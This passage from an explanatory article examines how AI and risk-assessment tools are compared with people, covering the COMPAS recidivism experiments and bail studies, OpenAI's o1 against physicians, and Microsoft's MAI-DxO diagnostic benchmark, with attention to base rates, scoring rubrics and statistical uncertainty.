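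Two well-known experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether such tools predict better than people. Both used non-expert online volunteers, paid a few dollars each, so neither compared a tool with judges.

### The two experiments

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College randomly selected 1,000 defendants from a file of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

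Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that the volunteers were right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%, a difference that chance could explain. The 67% comes from a majority vote among the 20 volunteers who judged each defendant. Like the radiologists' median ratings in the mammography study, it measures the performance of a panel, but panels of 20 do not normally decide bail. Individual volunteers were right 62% of the time on average, and their scores ranged from 38% to 80%, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018).

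The announcement also contrasted the seven facts given to volunteers with the 137 that COMPAS uses. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant disputes this, explaining that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the prediction. Dressel and Farid's stronger argument was that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. If two facts provide most of the available information, it is less surprising that untrained people who see those facts do about as well as the software.

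Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied its conditions. Their 645 volunteers, also from Mechanical Turk, made 32,250 predictions. Only some received feedback after each answer. The researchers added three datasets with lower base rates, and in two of these they gave some volunteers ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. They asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, then counted any estimate above 50% as a yes.

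They got nearly the original result under the original conditions, but a very different one when volunteers predicted arrests for violent crime among the same 1,000 defendants.

| Accuracy | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Volunteers with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Volunteers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

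The figures for volunteers with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

### What 89% accuracy means

COMPAS was 89% accurate at predicting violent reoffending, 29 percentage points above volunteers who got no feedback. But Lin and colleagues point out that predicting "no" for everyone is just as accurate, so COMPAS's accuracy is no evidence that it can tell violent reoffenders from other people.

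Other results show that it can, to a modest extent. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the Broward County records and published the counts in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, a much lower threshold than a 50% chance of violence. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| COMPAS, medium or high score counted as "yes" | Any new offence | Violent offence |
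|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,454 |
| Base rate | 45% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 53% |
| Specificity | 68% | 72% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 55% | 89% |

At this threshold COMPAS found 389 of the 736 violent reoffenders, and its accuracy was 70%. This threshold is more informative than the 50% threshold, where accuracy was 89% but no better than that of a rule that predicts no one will reoffend violently.

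ProPublica wrote that the score was right 61% of the time for reoffending in general but only 20% of the time for violence. Both figures are positive predictive values, and they differ almost entirely because of the base rates. A medium or high score multiplied the odds of reoffending in general by 1.94 and the odds of violent reoffending by 1.89, so COMPAS separated people who reoffended from those who didn't about equally well in both cases.

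The volunteers' 60% accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Of 1,000 defendants, about 110 had a new arrest for violence, and 60% accuracy means 400 wrong answers. At most 110 of those were missed cases, so at least 290 were false alarms. The volunteers therefore predicted violence for between 29% and 51% of defendants, when the true figure was 11%, and their sensitivity could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

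Someone who ranks defendants as well as COMPAS does could still score this low. ProPublica's estimate for COMPAS's violence score corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.65. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for mammograms, a predictor with that AUC would be 60% accurate if it predicted reoffending for 42% of defendants. Much of the 29-point gap may therefore come from how readily the volunteers predicted reoffending.

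Lin and colleagues' ranking results are a better guide to skill. Volunteers without feedback had a lower AUC than the existing tools. But when the researchers built statistical models from the same few facts the volunteers saw, people and models ranked defendants about equally well. The models did better when both had the ten additional facts, because the volunteers made little use of them. In one dataset, 9% of people on probation later returned to prison. The half that volunteers rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely more than the 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, another widely used tool, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. This is good evidence that algorithms have a real advantage, which the accuracy figures did not show.

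The always-no comparison also weakens the original 2018 result. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's file that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy of 65%, but it raises the accuracy of predicting no for everyone from 55% to 64%. Measured by accuracy alone, COMPAS and the volunteers both did about as well as a rule that requires no information.

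Base rates are also central to the dispute that made COMPAS famous. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Yet among defendants with those scores, similar shares reoffended, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. The overall recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The base rates are uncertain because the records show arrests and charges, not crimes, and depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area.

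### Why people over-predict rare events

Lin and colleagues repeatedly told volunteers how common reoffending was, but those without feedback still overestimated it. Psychologists call this base rate neglect. People tend to judge how closely a description fits their idea of a violent offender, rather than starting from the fact that only 11 in 100 defendants have a new arrest for violence. A young man with several previous arrests may fit that idea well, but even among the Broward County defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence, four in five had no new arrest for violence within two years.

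The answer scale may have made the problem worse. Volunteers chose among six bands of probability, from "almost certainly NOT arrested" to "almost certainly arrested", and three were above 50%. For an event this rare, nearly all sensible answers are in the lowest bands. Someone who spread their answers evenly across the scale would have predicted an arrest half the time.

A volunteer who received feedback on 50 defendants would see only five or six arrests for violence. People usually learn a base rate better from experience than from being told it, and these volunteers gradually predicted fewer arrests. Their accuracy was 83%, but a volunteer who always predicted no arrest would have reached 89%, so the figure doesn't show that they had become better at telling defendants apart. Lin and colleagues did not calculate an AUC for this group because its members kept changing how they used the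 scale. They expect that feedback could stop judges from predicting too many arrests, but that improving how judges rank defendants would be harder.

It is debatable whether removing feedback makes the test fairer to professionals. Judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released or sentenced, so the version without feedback is more realistic in that respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite experiments in which judges neglected base rates. But a judge has years of experience with local defendants, whereas the volunteers, going by their pay, spent about 15 minutes on all 50 cases. Judges can also act on a risk of violence they put below 50%, so a 50% threshold doesn't match their task. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new results.

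In another respect, both experiments made prediction easier for people than it is for judges. The participants read short descriptions containing only relevant facts, which help people to predict well, while a judge also has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court. Other research generally favours the tools. The meta-analysis *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* combined 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments and found that the tools predicted violent offending, and offending in general, significantly better than people who judged without a fixed procedure.

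### Comparing algorithms with judges

A gap in court records, known as the selective labels problem, makes it hard to compare AI directly with real judges. Researchers can see whether a defendant missed a court date or committed a new crime only if the judge released that defendant, so they don't know what the jailed defendants would have done.

Guessing the missing outcomes can bias the result. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 defendants the same risk score. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 miss their court date, and jails the other 40. At the same rate, 8 of the jailed defendants would have missed court if released. But the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that is not in the data, such as a threat made during the hearing, and the true number might have been 20. A researcher who assumed 8 would then make an algorithm that recommended releasing everyone look safer than it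 was.

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 study of bail decisions. The court assigned cases to judges randomly, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants on average. The researchers could therefore use the people whom lenient judges released to estimate what those jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions. They also chose a court where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so that a decision to jail someone could reasonably count as a prediction.

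In simulations, their algorithm, built for the study, could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. These gains depend on judges following the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones.

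In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had made every decision and released the same share of defendants. This is equivalent to comparing a radiologist and an AI at the same specificity. They handled the missing outcomes much as Kleinberg and colleagues did, by extrapolating from differences between judges with similar cases.

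On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The other 10%, only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

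A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggested the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial. In about half, chosen at random, the judge received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature alone. Because of the random assignment, the researchers could measure the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the PSA, even though some outcomes were missing. They could calculate only a range of possible error rates for the PSA acting alone, which the trial did not test.

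Seeing the PSA's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model the researchers tried as a replacement also did worse than the judge.

The PSA could have produced this result even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does, because it recommended cash bail more often. It did so in 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed cash bail in 25%. The error rate in this comparison counts an unnecessary demand for bail and a missed offender equally, and most defendants would not have reoffended or missed court. A harsher threshold therefore tends to produce more errors, just as the volunteers' readiness to predict violence lowered their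 accuracy. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County comparison tests the PSA at the threshold the county had chosen.

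## OpenAI's o1 against physicians: how answers were scored

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer medical questions in free text, so researchers who test them must decide which answers deserve credit, and how much, rather than set a threshold. These decisions shaped *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported comparison of AI with doctors. The team tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Five experiments used an early version, o1-preview, and the sixth used the finished o1.

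The team's 2024 preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Brodeur and colleagues had dropped "superhuman" from the title by the time Science published the paper in April 2026, but they still wrote in the abstract that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". The results support this claim much better in some experiments than in others.

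| Task | Cases | Human comparison group | Model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose difficult published cases | 143 | Physicians in an earlier study, on 101 cases | Right diagnosis in list: 78.3% | Lower than the model on the 101 cases |
| Write up clinical reasoning | 20 | Physicians in an earlier study | Perfect score: 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Plan tests and treatment | 5 | 46 physicians in an earlier trial | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
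| Diagnose unreleased cases | 6 | 25 physicians in an earlier trial | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| Estimate the probability of disease | 5 | 553 practitioners in an earlier survey | Usually closer to the reference values | Usually further away |
| Diagnose emergency patients | 76 | 2 physicians, tested for this study | 67.1% at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% at triage |

### First answer or anywhere in the list

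The 143 published cases are diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. Developers of diagnostic software have used the journal's puzzles as a test since the 1950s. For each case, o1-preview produced a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. Two physicians graded the lists. The same lists receive three very different scores, depending on what counts as success.

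| What counts as success | Share of 143 cases |
|---|---|
| The first diagnosis is right | 52% |
| The right diagnosis is anywhere in the list | 78.3% |
| The list contains something right, very close or potentially helpful | 97.9% |

In about 37 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Adding diagnoses to a list is like lowering the threshold of a medical test, because the list is more likely to include the right diagnosis but also gives doctors more wrong ones to rule out. A screening study would count those as false alarms and report a specificity. The scale used here has no equivalent, and the model's instructions did not limit the list's length.

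Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere on the list is reasonable for some purposes. A doctor who has run out of ideas may benefit from seeing a rare disease in sixth place. Long lists also don't explain the whole result, since o1-preview beat the physicians on the 101 shared cases even when only the first answer counted. On those cases, it scored 66.3% when only its first answer counted and 81.2% when any of its first ten did.

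The model might also have seen the published cases during training. It was right in 79.8% of the 109 cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of the 34 later ones, a difference that chance could explain. But with so few later cases, a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points, so memorization could have helped considerably without this comparison revealing it. Gustavo Carneiro, a machine learning professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, considered contamination unlikely but not ruled out.

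The team also asked o1-preview which tests to order next in 136 of the cases. Two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5%, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. No physicians answered the same question, so these figures can't show whether it chooses tests better than physicians do.

### How 89% and 34% came about

The most quoted result comes from five cases about management, meaning what to test, what to treat and how. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians who could use their normal reference sources but not AI. A statistical model that allowed for differences between cases estimated the gap at 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 59).

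The physicians' scores came from a randomised trial of whether access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, improves doctors' decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues first reported the trial in a 2024 preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, and Nature Medicine published it in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Panels of experts wrote a rubric for each case that awarded points for every answer they considered reasonable and deducted none for wrong answers.

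Goh and colleagues published one of the five rubrics in full. It concerns a 72-year-old woman who has short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. One question, worth nine of the case's 23 points, asks whether she should start a blood thinner and what would influence the decision. Recommending the drug earns two points, and naming relevant considerations, such as her preference or a standard stroke risk score, earns up to seven.

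They also published two physicians' answers, which scored 21 and 8. Both physicians chose an acceptable blood thinner and would have sent the woman home with the same type of heart monitor. They disagreed about whether to start the drug, which accounts for two of the 13 points between them. By the rubric's point values, the other 11 came from tests, considerations and uses of the monitor's data that one physician wrote down and the other did not. The longer answer shows more evidence of thought, but a doctor may weigh a patient's preferences without writing them down, and the physicians had one hour for up to five cases. Those without AI averaged about 11 and a half minutes per case.

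Allen Li criticised this kind of scoring in an online letter to Science, which he reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. He pointed out that in another of the five cases, a question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen and asking whether the patient can afford food each earn one point, and unnecessary tests lose no points. Li also cited a test plan that o1-preview wrote for one of the published puzzles. The patient had Crohn's disease, and the model suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score.

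Scores can depend heavily on how a rubric treats unnecessary items. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of 20 items. A physician suggests 8 steps, all on the rubric, and scores 8. An AI suggests 30 steps, of which 16 are on the rubric and 14 are unnecessary, and scores 16. Deducting half a point for each unnecessary step would lower the AI's score to 9, and deducting a full point would lower it to 2.

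Goh and colleagues defended their rubrics on the grounds that each question has a maximum score, which limits how much an answer can gain by listing more items, and that several standard medical exams also don't penalise wrong answers. They did find that longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 percentage points per 100 characters. At that rate, a 48-point lead would take about 16,000 extra characters per case, or more than 2,000 words, so length alone probably doesn't explain the lead. However, the rate comes from physicians working under time pressure, and it may be quite different for a model that can list every item a panel might think of.

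GPT-4 scored 42% on the same cases, little better than the physicians. This low score is compatible with Li's explanation, even though chatbots are known for long answers. GPT-4's published answer to the atrial fibrillation case is shorter than the high-scoring physician's and does not say whether the woman should take a blood thinner. The score is also compatible with o1-preview being much better at planning care. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by limiting the length of all answers and deducting points for harmful or wasteful steps.

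Goh and colleagues warned that a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a fail, because the rubrics covered far more than good care requires. The doctors' score of 34% therefore does not mean that they got two thirds of their decisions wrong.

### Comparing a new model with old scores

In all but the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with people who had answered the questions in earlier studies, most of which had some of the same authors. Using earlier results saves money and gives large comparison groups, but it means the model and the people were tested under different conditions.

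Li objected that the physicians had been scored on different cases and by different graders. He was mistaken about the management cases, since o1-preview answered the same five as the physicians. The grading is a more serious concern. In the original trial, the graders scored a mix of GPT-4's and physicians' answers without knowing which were which. The later graders scored only o1-preview's answers, so they knew the source. That might shift scores by a few points, but it seems unlikely to shift them by 48.

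The sample of model answers was also small. The physicians' 34% summarises 197 completed cases, but the model's 89% summarises 15 answers, three for each case. An earlier version of the preprint used one answer per case and reported a median of 86%. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would do on other cases, and five cases cover little of medicine.

### Results without a clear lead

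The model could not have memorized the six diagnostic cases, because their owners have kept them private. Its median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with their usual resources and 76% for physicians who also had GPT-4. Its estimated lead over the first group of physicians was 20.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so it narrowly missed statistical significance.

o1-preview's lead of 20 points is not small, so Li is too harsh in counting this among the tests where AI's advantage is "small or absent". The interval is wide mainly because the model gave only six answers, one per case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the earlier trial that supplied the physicians' scores. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. o1-preview had a slightly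 higher median than GPT-4 on the same cases, so it would be surprising if it were no better than those physicians.

The results for "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions that do the most harm if overlooked, are more worrying. At the first presentation of a case, o1-preview's median list included 92% of them, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees. Each group had only 16 to 18 responses, too few to detect a modest difference either way. In the same cases, o1-preview had near-perfect scores for writing up its reasoning, so a model can evidently excel at explaining a diagnosis without a demonstrable lead in spotting dangerous ones.

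o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners on 11 of the 12 probability estimates listed in the preprint. Many practitioners neglected base rates, as the volunteers in the reoffending experiments did. For the probability of breast cancer after a positive test, the practitioners' median estimate was 50% and the model's was 2.8%, while the reference range was 3% to 9%. But for a urinary tract infection after a positive test, the practitioners estimated 80% and the model 90%, when the true probability was at most 8.3%.

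### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoids most of these problems. The patients came from a random sample of people who arrived at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. Two senior physicians and two AI models, o1 and GPT-4o, received the same text from each patient's record at three stages and could list at most five diagnoses at each stage. The cap prevents anyone from scoring higher by listing more diagnoses. Matching specificities serves the same purpose in comparisons of screening tests.

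Two other physicians read the full records, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnoses, and then graded the lists. Software had reduced every list to plain disease names so that style would not reveal the source. When asked whether a list came from a human or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

The table turns the published percentages into patients. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. (Li describes the 67.1% as the share of cases where the correct diagnosis was at the top of the list, but it could be anywhere among the five.)

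| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| On admission to hospital | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 led the first physician by nine patients and the second by 13. On admission, it led the first physician by two. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third.

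A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. If researchers repeated the study many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for o1's 62 of 76 patients on admission runs from about 71% to 89%. The interval for the first physician's 60 runs from about 68% to 87%, so the two overlap almost completely.

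Comparing separate intervals wastes information, however, because everyone diagnosed the same patients. Patients whom both o1 and a physician got right, or both got wrong, don't help to show which is better. Only those on whom they differed do. The nine-patient lead at triage could have arisen in many ways, including these two:

| | o1 right, first physician wrong | First physician right, o1 wrong | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
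|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely differed | 12 patients | 3 patients | about 4% |
| They often differed | 24 patients | 15 patients | about 20% |

Both rows give the published scores of 51 and 42, but the first is fairly good evidence that o1 is better and the second is weak evidence. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell which row matches the actual results, so these studies should publish the number of patients on whom each pair of readers differed. Brodeur and colleagues did so for the 70 published puzzles that both o1-preview and GPT-4 had answered. o1-preview did better on 17, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they tied on 48.

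On admission, o1 was right about two more patients than the first physician, and even comparing their answers patient by patient could not show that this lead was more than chance. If o1 had been right about two patients whom the physician got wrong, and the two had agreed on all the others, a gap of that size would still arise by chance half the time, as often as two coin tosses land on the same side. This doesn't show that o1 and the physician were equally good. Li called o1 "equivalent" to the physicians on admission, but it was right about nine more patients than the second one. Showing equivalence would take a much larger study with a margin fixed in advance, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

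The grading also adds some uncertainty. The graders initially agreed on the 0-to-5 score for only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Many of those disagreements would not have changed whether a list counted as correct, but changing that result for only two lists would be enough to erase o1's final lead over the first physician.

### Who the two physicians were

All these calculations account for chance in the choice of patients, but not in the choice of physicians, and there were only two physicians. On admission, their scores differed by seven patients, more than three times o1's lead over the better one. A third physician might well have beaten o1 at that stage, or done worse than both colleagues.

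Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, who mostly look after patients already in hospital. Emergency physician Kristen Panthagani noted in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the two fell behind o1 at the stages where emergency doctors normally take charge, of which there were two, and roughly kept up at the stage closest to their own work. NPR corrected a headline about the study after such criticism. The study did not include emergency doctors, who might have done better at triage.

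Panthagani also objected to the task. An emergency doctor seeing someone with chest pain first wants to rule out what could kill the patient, so a good list of five may include several unlikely but deadly conditions and leave out heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, that list counts as wrong. She would prefer to know how often the AI misses a deadly condition. The sample also included only patients admitted to a ward or intensive care, so it could not show whether o1 would raise unnecessary alarm about the many patients whom emergency doctors send home.

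The gap may have narrowed for at least two reasons. Li suggests that AI's advantage is greatest when information is scarce and fades as more comes in. Another possible reason is that the later records included the treating doctors' assessments and plans. By the time of admission, o1 and the two physicians could all read what the hospital's doctors thought was wrong, which would bring their answers closer together whatever their ability. Even the triage notes contained a nurse's presumptive diagnosis. The experiment therefore tested how well each could give a second opinion on a record that other professionals had written.

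### The authors' cautions and the case for trials

Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where a patient should go than about the final diagnosis. The model received only text, while doctors also use scans, sounds and a patient's appearance. The researchers add that the vignettes in the other experiments, which clinicians had tidied up for teaching, may overstate how well AI handles ordinary records. Adam Rodman, a senior author, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

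Rodman put the central claim more narrowly in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, an interview with Narang (2026). He said the study shows that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data, not just on artificial vignettes. It does not show that using the models improves care. He thinks they are good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but poor at much of the gathering, such as examining a patient or noticing hesitation in a voice. This is a sound defence of the emergency result, but not an answer to Li's objection to the management rubric.

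The team mainly recommends prospective trials, which follow patients from the point where doctors start using a tool. The earlier trials show that AI can score well alone without helping physicians much. On the six unreleased cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. On the five management cases, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points. Peter Brodeur told DHI, in *AI vs. physicians* (2026), that the next step is to find out whether physicians make better decisions with such models than with conventional resources.

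Trials could also show who is harmed when the AI is wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that the study does not analyse whether o1's errors are concentrated among older people, patients with unusual symptoms or those who don't speak English. Seventy-six patients would be too few to show this.

### Later models and other scoring rules

OpenAI has since replaced o1, and later systems have done better on some tests. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* describes Dr. CaBot, which put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases, compared with 24% for 20 internists. A long list gives no advantage when only the first diagnosis counts, so the result strengthens the case that AI's lead on diagnostic puzzles is real. An AI model, GPT-4.1, judged which answers were correct.

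Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports less flattering results for 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Researchers revealed 29 cases in stages, starting with little more than age, sex and symptoms. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the facts, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. This study and the Boston triage study may have given credit for different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. A list can include the right diagnosis and still be inappropriate as a whole, for example because it omits something dangerous.

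Physicians outscored o1-preview, the model that scored 89% on management, on a third kind of test. A script concordance test adds a new fact to an uncertain case and asks how much it should change the doctor's opinion. Answers earn credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose them. PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that o1-preview scored 58.2%, ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified physicians. They chose strong, definite answers too often. Such answers lose points when the panel thinks a new fact should change little, whereas the management rubric deducted nothing for a wrong answer.

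## Microsoft's diagnostic system: which cases, and what the doctors could use

In most of the o1 study, the model received each case as a finished text. A doctor seeing a new patient has to gather most of that information by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to measure this skill, and an AI system that does very well on it. In June 2025 the company announced that the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. By October 2026, when Science published the study, the ratio was 2.3 for physicians who could look things up and 1.7 on more typical cases. The AI's score had hardly changed, but the doctors scored higher when they could use reference materials, and higher on ordinary patients than on medical puzzles.

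### How the benchmark works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, a set of 304 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine turned into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms have not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or AI system can then ask about the patient's history and physical examination, order specific tests, or give a single final diagnosis, which ends the case.

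A language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings. It has the full published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules written by physicians about what a doctor could learn from each question or test. It rejects vague requests. In early trials it answered "Not Available" when the published case lacked a result, but this revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. The researchers therefore had it make up plausible results that look the same as the real ones. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

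The made-up results may still make the cases easier than real ones. Nori and colleagues published a transcript in which Microsoft's system investigates a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. After some investigation, the system suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. It noted which biopsy findings would prove this and which pattern on leg X-rays would strongly suggest it, then ordered both tests. The Gatekeeper made up results that showed both. Real biopsies are sometimes inconclusive, and real patients don't always have the textbook findings. Doctors got made-up results too, so these probably raise everyone's score, but they help most when someone has already thought of the right disease.

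A second language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. It means the core disease is right and the patient's care would stay largely the same. Only one answer counts, so a long list of possibilities earns no credit. Microsoft's own physicians checked the Judge by grading 112 answers and disagreed with it on five, mostly because they found its grading too strict.

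The benchmark also tracks costs. Each visit to a doctor costs $300, and test prices are based on a large US health system's list. Tracking costs serves the same purpose as deducting points for unnecessary tests, which the rubrics in the o1 study did not do.

### One model playing five doctors

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a procedure for using an existing language model. The model plays five doctors who discuss the case. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks for mistakes. They then agree whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several such panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

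The 2025 results show how much each part contributed. All the MAI-DxO versions in the table used o3, an OpenAI model.

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

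The doctors answered only the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems answered all 304. This probably did not exaggerate the AI's lead, because Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

Most of the lead over doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% without any panel. The panel mainly cut costs, although it also made weaker models considerably more accurate. According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, better underlying models still accounted for much of the system's progress, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

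The table also shows the risk of combining the best figures from different versions. The headline of Ticong (2025), *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*, read "85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors". But the version that was about 20% cheaper scored 79.9%, and the version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors. On the other hand, comparing cost per case is unfair to the more accurate side when the other is usually wrong. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and $8,400 for the most expensive version of MAI-DxO.

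### What the doctors could use

Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used a text chat to query the same Gatekeeper as the AI. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced the results, acknowledged that the physicians had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI. The researchers had also barred search engines, because the original cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms.

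The physicians could take as long as they liked, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes and ordered 7.2 tests per case. The best physician got 41% of cases right, which was below GPT-4o's score.

King and Nori defended the restrictions as "a fair comparison to raw human performance". That comparison is reasonable but narrow. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, and nobody removes what a language model learned from textbooks before testing it. Researchers can prevent doctors from looking up the answers without imposing these restrictions, for example by using unpublished cases, as one experiment in the o1 study did.

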